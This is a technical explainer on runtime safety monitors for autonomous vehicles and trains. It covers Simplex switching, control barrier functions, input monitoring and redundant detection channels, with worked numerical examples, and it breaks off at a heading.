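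Mobileye treats perception and driving decisions as separate engineering problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can validate perception on recorded data, because the correct answers do not depend on how other drivers react. They expect to reach a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour with around 100,000 hours of recordings by combining redundant sensing systems. That estimate holds only if the systems rarely fail together, but heavy fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

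## Monitors that override unsafe commands

A runtime monitor can enforce a safety envelope while the vehicle is moving, so engineers don't have to prove in advance that the learned controller will always give good commands. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a learned controller that proposes commands, a fallback controller that does little except keep the vehicle safe, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the vehicle. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback but not the learned controller.

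### One cycle of Simplex

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a small ground robot whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration b, the fallback can prevent a collision from any state in which the braking distance, v²/(2b), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. These states form the recoverable region.

In each cycle, the monitor receives the robot's state and the learned controller's command, and predicts where that command would take the robot by the next cycle. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes to the motors. If not, the fallback takes over while the robot is still inside the region. A robot that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, whatever the learned controller outputs.

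The monitor can predict the next step by simulating it, if the robot's movement is fully predictable, or by calculating every state the robot could reach in that step. It can also shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one step and check only whether the present state lies inside the smaller region. This last method takes the least computing but leads to the most interventions, because it does not take the controller's proposed command into account.

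### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its fallback is to brake at 7 m/s². The braking distance is 28.6 m, but a monitor that waits until the measured gap is 28.6 m will act too late to prevent a crash, because the distance reading may be 0.1 s old when it arrives, the monitor may need 0.05 s to compute, and the brakes may take 0.2 s to build up pressure. If the monitor runs every 0.1 s and accepts a command, its next decision uses a reading taken 0.1 s later. Braking based on that reading starts τ = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.45 s after the first reading was taken.

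In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at a throughout this time. The monitor may therefore accept a command only if the gap D satisfies

D > v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)²/(2b).

With a = 2 m/s², the car covers 9.2 m before it brakes and another 31.2 m while braking, so the limit is 40.4 m. This is about 12 m more than the 28.6 m the car would need if its brakes worked instantly. If the monitor used 28.6 m as its limit, the car could hit the lorry at 46 km/h. The formula is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) following distance for a stationary car ahead, with the response time split into its parts. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds about 2.7 m, so the calculation needs the longest possible delays, not the average ones.

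### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a car would stay parked after the first intervention. If the monitor returns control as soon as the car is back in the recoverable region, the learned controller may repeat the command that triggered the intervention, and the two controllers then alternate. Phan and colleagues use stricter conditions for returning control. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if no new intervention would follow, or it can wait until the car is well away from the switching limit.

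They also retrain the network while the fallback is driving, and found that the training method matters. In a test with a simulated pendulum, they trained networks for a million time steps with two learning algorithms. When the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement, the resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. When the program instead trained the network on its own command, with a penalty attached, the resulting networks issued none. A developer who merely trains a network behind an active monitor may therefore get a controller that constantly triggers it.

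### Correcting a command

A monitor can also change a command without handing over to another controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining the two methods. The monitor would correct single bad commands and switch to the fallback when an assumption behind the safety argument fails.

Clipping is the simplest correction. The monitor replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. For steering, the range can depend on speed. If a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase must keep its sideways acceleration below 3 m/s², it may turn its front wheels by up to 6.9 degrees at 30 km/h, but only 0.4 degrees at 120 km/h.

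Clipping keeps the car from skidding, but it cannot detect a command that is within the limits but wrong for the scene, such as zero brake pressure with a pedestrian ahead. Even 0.4 degrees of steering at 120 km/h moves the car about 1.5 m sideways within a second, which is enough to hit a motorcyclist in the next lane. Catching such commands requires limits that depend on what is around the car, so the monitor needs its own perception.

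If the learned controller scores several commands, the monitor can pick the highest-scoring one that passes its safety check, as the shield in the motorway case study did. If the command is continuous, such as an acceleration, a safety filter can calculate the permitted value closest to the one proposed. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies such a filter to a controller that smooths traffic flow but is not necessarily safe.

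Letting the controller try again after a rejection can undermine a monitor that relies on statistical tests. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after 50. They prove that the monitor should instead fix the set of permitted commands in advance and limit the probability that this set contains an unsafe command. That limit holds for every controller, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the monitor's safety argument.

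### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h, which is calculated from the vehicle's state and is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) requires every command to satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. This lets h fall quickly when the vehicle is far from danger, more slowly as h nears zero, and not at all at zero. Some earlier rules never allowed h to fall, so a car could not approach an obstacle even from a safe distance.

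Suppose the controller commands a speed, and the car must stay at least 20 m from a fixed obstacle. Then h = gap − 20 m. The gap shrinks at the car's speed v, so dh/dt = −v. With the rule dh/dt ≥ −0.5·h, the speed limit is

v ≤ 0.5·(gap − 20).

At a gap of 40 m, the car may approach at no more than 10 m/s. If the network outputs 14 m/s, the filter reduces it to 10 m/s, but a command of 8 m/s passes unchanged. If the car always drives at the limit, after two seconds the gap is 27.4 m and the car is moving at 3.7 m/s. The gap keeps shrinking toward 20 m but never reaches it.

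This assumes that the car can slow down as quickly as the speed limit falls. At 10 m/s the limit falls by 5 m/s every second, which a car with good brakes can match. At 30 m/s it falls by 15 m/s every second, which requires more grip than ordinary tyres have.

Most vehicle controllers command acceleration or braking, and for them h has to depend on speed. With h = gap − 20, the rate dh/dt is still −v and does not contain the acceleration a. If the car is 40 m away at 15 m/s, it already breaks the rule, and no brake command can change that at the same instant. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem. With h = gap − 20 − v²/(2b), the rate becomes dh/dt = −v − v·a/b, and the rule limits the acceleration to

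a ≤ b·(0.5·h/v − 1).

For a car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that achieve b = 6 m/s², the limits are:

| Gap to the obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 46.7 m | 1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 26.7 m | −2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 6.7 m | −5 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

The filter starts with gentle braking and requires full braking only at the boundary. It never requires more than the brakes can deliver, so at least one command is always permitted.

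Including speed in h does not ensure safety if h leaves out the braking limit. Ames and colleagues first tried h = gap − 1.8·v for adaptive cruise control, based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. In their simulation, the car kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits for acceleration and braking. The rule can also be unsafe when the obstacle is stationary, because at 30 m/s it allows a gap of 54 m, but stopping at 6 m/s² takes 75 m. Ames and colleagues then built barrier functions that take the braking limit into account.

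A proof about a barrier function also depends on the model of the vehicle. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a filter on a full-size lorry without its trailer. The filter kept the lorry safe in simulation, but the real lorry did not keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard, because the simple model left out how the braking system behaved. The researchers measured the difference between commanded and actual braking and added a margin for it to the rule, after which the lorry braked early enough.

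*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering, or rapid switching between commands, as a drawback of safety filters. Ames and colleagues proved that their basic filter changes its commands smoothly, which prevents chattering, but the proof does not cover the version with braking limits that a real car needs.

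### The doer and the checker

Safety engineers also call the learned controller the "doer" and the monitor, together with its fallback, the "checker". This split fits decomposition, a rule in ISO 26262 that lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop one or both to a lower automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) than the requirement itself. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM, where QM (quality management) stands for ordinary development without an ASIL. In a doer/checker design, the network is usually QM and the checker is ASIL D, so engineers do not have to trace requirements to the network's weights.

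Decomposition is justified only if the checker can fulfil the safety requirement alone. If it prevents collisions with obstacles ahead whatever the doer commands, the doer's faults do not matter for that requirement. But everything the checker relies on then has to meet ASIL D, including its sensors, the software that calculates the distance, the fallback and the connection to the brakes, so the checker cannot take its distances from a QM network. Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

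Two parts shown separately in a design diagram are not necessarily independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that a Simplex design does not by itself establish any safety level or prove that one part cannot disturb the other. Engineers have to examine the sensors, power supply, processors, communication, timing and memory that the two parts share. For example, a neural network that overloads a shared memory could delay the checker by 0.2 s, which would use up more than 5 m of the gap in the earlier example. A drop in a shared power supply could stop both parts at once. Separate hardware removes many of these common-cause failures, but it does not help if both parts use the same wrong object list.

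### A monitor with its own perception

No check of the learned detector's object list can make up for a pedestrian who is missing from it. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that call for different decisions, such as a clear road and a road with a pedestrian on it. They prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α limits the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe command, β is the probability that it fails to permit a useful one, and δ measures how well its data distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If both roads produce the same object list, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car proceed on 95 per cent of clear roads then also lets it proceed at least 95 per cent of the time when the pedestrian is there. With a second sensor that raises δ to 0.9, this minimum falls to 5 per cent. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may also help, but only if the missed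 pedestrian makes the image look unusual.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own obstacle detection. A conventional algorithm uses geometry to separate LiDAR points into ground and obstacles. It does not classify the obstacles, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The researchers derived how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and that the car might hit, the monitor applies the brakes.

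The guaranteed detection range D, less a small margin, sets a top speed of

v = √((b·L)² + 2·b·D) − b·L,

where b is the deceleration and L the monitor's computing delay. For the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, and braking at 7.5 m/s², the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This corresponds to a guaranteed range of only about 21 m, although the simulated scanner reached 100 m. The calculation also assumed a delay of 0.01 s. In the researchers' own measurements, the monitor's two stages took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds. Using their sum lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, and brakes that need 0.2 s to build up pressure lower it to 16.0 m/s.

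Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle and deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output in a third of them. In these runs, the monitored car did as well below the speed limit as a car that braked fully from the start. The researchers also ran the algorithm on real recordings with 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to objects that the algorithm had split in two. However, the objects came from only 16 clear-weather scenes, which means many were the same vehicle in successive frames.

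Perception Simplex replaces an unknown failure rate with limits that engineers can state and check. Its guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. Low objects and fog shorten the range, and the analysis covers only separating obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that remove false detections.

### Synergistic Simplex

The geometric algorithm cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so Perception Simplex also brakes for some vehicles beside the car's path. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use lane positions from the learned system, although safety standards normally rule this out. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

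The researchers derived conditions for using learned outputs in this way. They represented the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another wherever an error can spread from the first to the second. The monitor may use an output if no chain of arrows connects it to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition. A preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single error there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. Outputs calculated from the detector's results would create a loop, which the proof does not cover.

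Under these conditions, the system keeps the original guarantee if only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection also fails, neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex has a guarantee, and Synergistic Simplex is riskier. If both functions are wrong and an error has a 50 per cent chance of spreading along each arrow, the probability of an unsafe result is 75 per cent without a monitor, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

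Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane positions is in danger anyway, just as a car with failed brakes is. The comparison is generous to the lane detector, which is a neural network, because engineers develop brakes to a high integrity level. In the test system, a single end-to-end model, TransFuser++, detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare could make both outputs wrong at once even if neither depends on the other, so the condition does not rule out common-cause failures.

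The tests took place in a simulator with clear weather, stationary obstacles and no other traffic. The researchers made the learned system miss the obstacle in every run and assumed that lane detection was correct.

| Design | Collisions in 10 runs, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed in 10 runs, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
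| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5 without one. The new design can also send the violated limits back to the planner, which may then propose another manoeuvre before the monitor brakes. TransFuser++ cannot accept them, so the researchers tested this part separately with another planner. That planner completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in the car's lane, usually by changing lanes early. Nobody has yet tested both parts in one vehicle system.

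### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Developers sometimes train a neural network to serve as a barrier function. This neural certificate guarantees safety only if it meets the mathematical conditions for a barrier function, and verifying them for every state can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a method that verifies only the part of the certificate that the system may need next.

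At each step, the monitor calculates all states the system could reach within a look-ahead time. It needs the limits on the controller's commands but no access to the controller. If none of these states is unsafe, the monitor waits for the next step. Otherwise, it finds where the certificate's boundary runs through the reachable states and checks whether the conditions hold there. A network of ReLU neurons is linear wherever the same neurons are active, so the monitor can check the boundary piece by piece with linear inequalities. If the conditions fail on any piece, the monitor triggers the fallback.

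The monitor's look-ahead time must allow for the time that checking takes. Suppose a new measurement arrives every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to make the system safe. A check that starts now delivers its result up to ε seconds later, and that result must remain valid for another ε seconds, until the next one arrives. The monitor therefore has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead. If measurements arrive every 0.1 s and the fallback is a stop that takes 4 s, the look-ahead time is 4.2 s.

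The researchers tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 s. A conventional verifier took 50 and 253 seconds to prove two small certificates correct, found a third unsafe, and did not finish checking a fourth within two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for each certificate. With a look-ahead of 4 seconds, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs for each of the two larger certificates. With 20 seconds, it found them in 164 and 181 runs. A faulty certificate can therefore be good enough for the states a system visits, but a longer look-ahead triggers the fallback far more often.

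The monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes within the 0.1 s interval, and an average check time does not show this. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may slow down near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor must verify many pieces. If the system is already very close to the boundary, the fallback may also start too late.

### When the intervention causes the crash

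Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that emergency braking is safety-related because wrongful braking can cause severe harm. They call it safe if, from every state in a known safe set, it leads only to states in that set. For a car, the set must account for the traffic behind, because braking hard for a false detection can cause a rear-end collision.

In a doer/checker design, the requirement not to brake without reason applies to the checker too, because nothing else checks its commands. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly brakes in one out of a million will brake without reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring a second measurement to confirm the obstacle removes false alarms that last for one frame, but not those caused by a persistent reflection. It also adds 2.7 m to the distance at which the monitor must act in the earlier example.

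Early, gentle braking is often the better remedy. The barrier function in the table above requires braking at 2 m/s² at a gap of 80 m, which gives the driver behind time to react and the sensors time to correct a false detection. Rear-facing sensors can help the monitor choose how hard to brake when there is room to spare. But if the obstacle is real and close, the monitor has to brake fully even with a car close behind.

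### Where the fallback can go

A fallback that only brakes suits most trains, but it can leave a car stopped in a live motorway lane. Perception Simplex can only brake, and its designers deliberately limit when it may intervene. If the learned system misses a deer, the monitor brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the monitor stops intervening, even if the car then hits the animal, because swerving might cause a worse collision with other vehicles and the monitor cannot compare the two outcomes.

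The fallback's abilities also limit the learned controller, since the monitor must reject any command that leads outside the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues therefore give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and choose between them according to the situation, which enlarges the region. For a car, one fallback might brake in the lane and another might steer to the hard shoulder. But the second needs verified steering and a reliable way to detect the shoulder and any vehicles on it, so more of the system has to be simple and verifiable.

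The car can also carry a complete path to a safe stop, checked in advance, at all times. It replaces this path only when a new one passes the monitor's check, and follows the old one if the new one fails. The old path remains safe only if other road users behave as the check assumed.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving monitors focus on collisions, the drivable area and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They may accept a turn that avoids a collision but leaves the vehicle without enough charge to reach its destination. A developer can reduce the risk of a limited fallback by choosing an operational design domain (ODD) that suits it. A car that can only stop in its lane is far less dangerous on a street with a 30 km/h limit than on a motorway without a hard shoulder.

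## Monitors that check whether the input is familiar

Checking commands against the object list does not help when the list is wrong. An input monitor examines the image, or the sensor that produced it, for signs that the perception software may be unreliable. It can only warn that the object list may be wrong, not locate a missed pedestrian, so the reaction has to be general, such as slowing down, alerting a human driver or switching to a fallback controller.

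*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show why no single monitor is enough. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD), and a check that the car is in Europe rules it out. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples of it, which a comparison with those images may reveal. If the network has failed to learn a sign that the training images do contain, neither check helps, because the image is not unusual.

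### Operating conditions and sensor health

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with written limits. For a car, these might cover its position on a map, its speed, the light level and the visibility. The monitor consists of explicit rules, so engineers can verify it like other conventional software. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles away or banks by more than 10 degrees. For railways, a German specification for describing ODDs, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, has been available since May 2025.

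A vehicle need not stop whenever the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions. If fog cuts the range at which a car can dependably detect obstacles to 60 m, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² can still drive at about 92 km/h and stop within that distance. But the monitor can only check conditions that are measured. The landing ODD excluded fog, but the data for each image recorded the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather, so the monitor could not enforce that limit.

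A sensor-health check tests whether a camera is delivering usable images. It can measure the time since the last frame, the sharpness of edges or the share of pixels at maximum brightness. For instance, the software might alert the driver and reduce speed if more than a fifth of the pixels stay at maximum for half a second.

Such a check can fail. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and has software to detect when they are degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the check might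 have made a difference in three of the nine. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. These times matter because a car at 120 km/h travels 100 m if the driver needs three seconds to take over.

### Comparing an input with the training data

An out-of-distribution detector scores how far an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar images, such as 95 per cent, passes.

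The landing study used a simple version that works on the image alone. It measures brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). The researchers fitted a curve to the values of each property in the training images and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. An image triggers an alarm if any of its four values falls in an extreme range.

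Other detectors use the network's outputs. A classifier that gives three classes the scores 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 appears more certain than one that gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a threshold of 0.7 on the highest score would reject only the second result. However, networks are often highly confident when they are wrong. Checking confidence scores also cannot reveal a person whom an object detector has missed, because that person has no entry on the object list and therefore no score.

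Activation monitors examine values inside the network. In the box method, developers record the range of each chosen value over all correct detections in the training data. If one value always lay between 0.2 and 0.9 and another between 1.1 and 3.0, a detection with values of 0.5 and 4.2 falls outside the box and triggers an alarm. Practical versions sort the recorded values into clusters and draw a box around each, so that the gaps between clusters also count as unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues applied this to values from the detector's own detections, so the monitor again has nothing to examine when the detector misses an object completely.

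A monitor can also use a separate network for the comparison, so that it needs no access to the network it monitors. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) pass each camera image through a large network pretrained on a wide range of pictures. This network turns the image into a list of several hundred numbers. A statistical model then estimates how densely the lists from the monitored network's training images cluster around this one, and a low density triggers the alarm.

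### Disagreement between networks, frames and sensors

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. If five networks give a possible pedestrian scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.05, the average is 0.31, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the object. But the networks disagree strongly. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, so a monitor with a limit of 0.15 would raise an alarm, and the planner could treat the pedestrian as present until the car is closer. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less training because developers train only one network, then run it several times with different neurons switched off at random. In both methods, the outputs may agree on a wrong answer, especially if the training data lacked similar cases.

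Consistency checks compare outputs that should agree. If a detector reports a cyclist 30 m ahead in five frames and nothing in the sixth, the software can keep the cyclist on the object list for another half second and slow the car. Other rules flag a pedestrian 4 m tall, or an object that changes from "car" to "person". A monitor might also raise an alarm if the camera and the laser scanner disagree about an object's distance by more than 2 m.

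These checks depend on at least one correct report. In one case in *RailVQA* (2026), which describes a system for interpreting images from trains, a detector consistently reported no objects in 20 successive frames while a bicycle lay across the rail. The designers warned a second, general-purpose model that the detector often misses bicycles, rocks and debris, and told it to rely on the images alone. The second model then identified the bicycle.

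### Alarms per hour

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second and wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of them raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor would raise 36,000 false alarms for every real one, and drivers or remote staff would soon stop trusting it. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor must wrongly reject fewer than three in every 100 million frames.

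The usual remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. That is about one needless reaction in 28,000 hours. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 s, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 6.7 m.

Errors in successive frames are correlated, because a cause such as low sun is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames each, and 81 per cent of the runs last at least three frames. The three-frame rule therefore leaves 2.9 needless reactions an hour. Reducing them to one in 100 hours would mean requiring 57 alarms in a row. The car would then react 5.6 s after the first alarm, having travelled 187 m, more than twice its braking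 distance.

The rule also delays the response to real hazards. Even if its errors are independent, a monitor that flags 80 per cent of the frames showing a hazard will flag all of three consecutive frames only about half the time.

### Results on driving images

Keser and colleagues treated street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as familiar and tested monitors on several sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. The table shows how many unfamiliar images their best type of monitor detected.

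| Unfamiliar images | Detected |
|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road (Lost and Found dataset) | 84% |
| Objects that an image generator added to street scenes | 98% |
| Simulated thin fog | 64% |
| Simulated dense fog | 100% |
| Real rain | 65% |

Older detectors did much worse on the real road hazards. Energy, which uses the network's output scores, accepted 97 per cent of these images, compared with 95 per cent of familiar images. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, accepted 43 per cent of the hazard images.

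Even the best monitor is far from usable to trigger emergency braking at this setting, because rejecting 5 per cent of familiar frames means 1,800 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. A stricter limit on false alarms would let more hazards pass. There is less evidence for trains. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey that covers track, vehicles and their surroundings, found that railways still make only limited use of such methods in operation.

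The detection rates in the table also do not give the probability of detecting an unknown event in service, because each is an average over selected images. Hodge and colleagues likewise warn that results depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar samples. The generated objects may have been easy to detect because the image generator left traces in them. As with scenario-based testing, calculating an overall probability would require a complete list of event types and the frequency of each, and the monitor might detect none of the events missing from the list.

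Service experience does not easily fill this gap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so operators track changes in the data instead. An operator can count a monitor's alarms, but an unfamiliar event that triggers no alarm may go unrecorded unless it leads to an incident. Tests provide more information about named conditions. In a case study of a driverless regional train, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes breaking robustness down into specific, well-defined conditions because measuring it as a whole is impractical.

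### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but wrong

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may trigger an alarm, although their colour is irrelevant to the task. A missed error is more serious. A network can give a wrong output with high confidence in an ordinary scene, and the monitor may then raise no alarm.

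Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how well monitors catch this second kind of error. They ran a standard object detector, YOLOv8, on 2,693 everyday, non-driving photographs from the COCO dataset, and it found 64.3 per cent of the people in them. They then tested three out-of-distribution detectors as monitors, set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the photographs these monitors accepted, YOLOv8 had still found only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent of the people. Given one photograph with a missed person and one without, the monitors ranked the two correctly 52 to 54 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

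The researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. With this monitor, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in accepted photographs, a higher share than before, but still missed more than one in seven. In images with rain, snow or fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Predicting failure directly is therefore much more effective than measuring unfamiliarity, but it requires labelled examples of failures. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds a delay, which the researchers have not yet measured.

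The landing study shows that a high rejection rate can achieve little. Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector errors stopped | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
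| Activations | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the images and stopped nearly half of the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have stopped about 41 per cent. The activation monitor stopped the most errors per image rejected. The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, which is right to reject an image from outside the permitted approach even if the detector finds the runway. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle.

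The results on deliberately degraded images depended on the type of degradation. With mild random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the detector was correct on 68 per cent of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39 per cent of the images, and the same monitor stopped only 16 per cent of these errors.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

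Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right one. For a railway signal, the set might contain only "stop", or both "stop" and "proceed", in which case the train can brake. For a pedestrian, the set can take the form of a margin around the detector's box.

Developers can choose a margin so that the enlarged box contains the whole person at least 95 per cent of the time. They take, say, 999 labelled examples that they did not use for training, measure how many pixels each box would have to grow to contain the person, and sort the results. If the 950th smallest is 12 pixels, the software adds 12 pixels to every box in service. A new case ranked with the 999 examples is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the first 950. In general, with n examples and a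 permitted error rate α, the margin is the value whose position in the sorted list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one needs a wide margin.

The new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the examples and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. Photographs drawn at random from the same large collection are exchangeable, but successive driving frames are not. If one frame shows a pedestrian at 40 m, the next will probably show the same pedestrian at 39 m, and shuffling the frames would produce a sequence that no drive could. Conditions also change, so a margin set using data from dry summer days may be too small in November.

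Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average over all cases. A 5 per cent error rate could mean that one box in 20 is wrong on every drive, or that every box is wrong on one drive in 20. The second pattern is much more dangerous, because the system cannot correct the error by waiting for the next frame.

Enlarging boxes does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely. An extension called conformal risk control can address such misses. According to *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), it keeps the expected value of a chosen loss, such as the false-negative rate, below a set level. For a pedestrian detector, developers would lower the confidence cut-off until the detector misses few enough people in the labelled examples, which would also produce more false detections. This guarantee also assumes exchangeability.

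Developers can come closer to exchangeability by counting a whole encounter with a pedestrian as one example, instead of counting each frame. But this leaves far fewer examples, and with n examples the developers cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1). A guarantee of no more than one failure in 10,000 encounters therefore requires at least 9,999 labelled encounters, drawn from the same mix of conditions that the vehicle will meet in service. After retraining the network, the developers have to run it on all these encounters again and recalculate the margin or cut-off.

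## Redundant detection channels on trains

Monitoring a single network leaves too many missed obstacles for a train with nobody on board. Engineers can instead have several detectors look for the same obstacle, so that the train is in danger only if all of them miss it. In a 2023 risk assessment of driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h on open lines, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that camera-based detection can meet a tolerable hazard rate (THR) of 10⁻⁷ per hour even if each detector misses one obstacle in 25. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the detectors miss different obstacles.

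### Two channels and a cautious voter

The basic unit of the design is a module with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two exchange no data. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing, which engineers can test by grouping images that take the same path through the code. A voter compares the two results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report an obstacle but disagree about the distance, the voter passes on the shorter distance. If the channels contradict each other for long, it also reports a fault. Unless the voter fails, the module misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it.

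The complete system has three modules and a further voter, which stops the train as soon as the modules disagree. The train therefore keeps running only while all six channels report a clear track.

### The calculation

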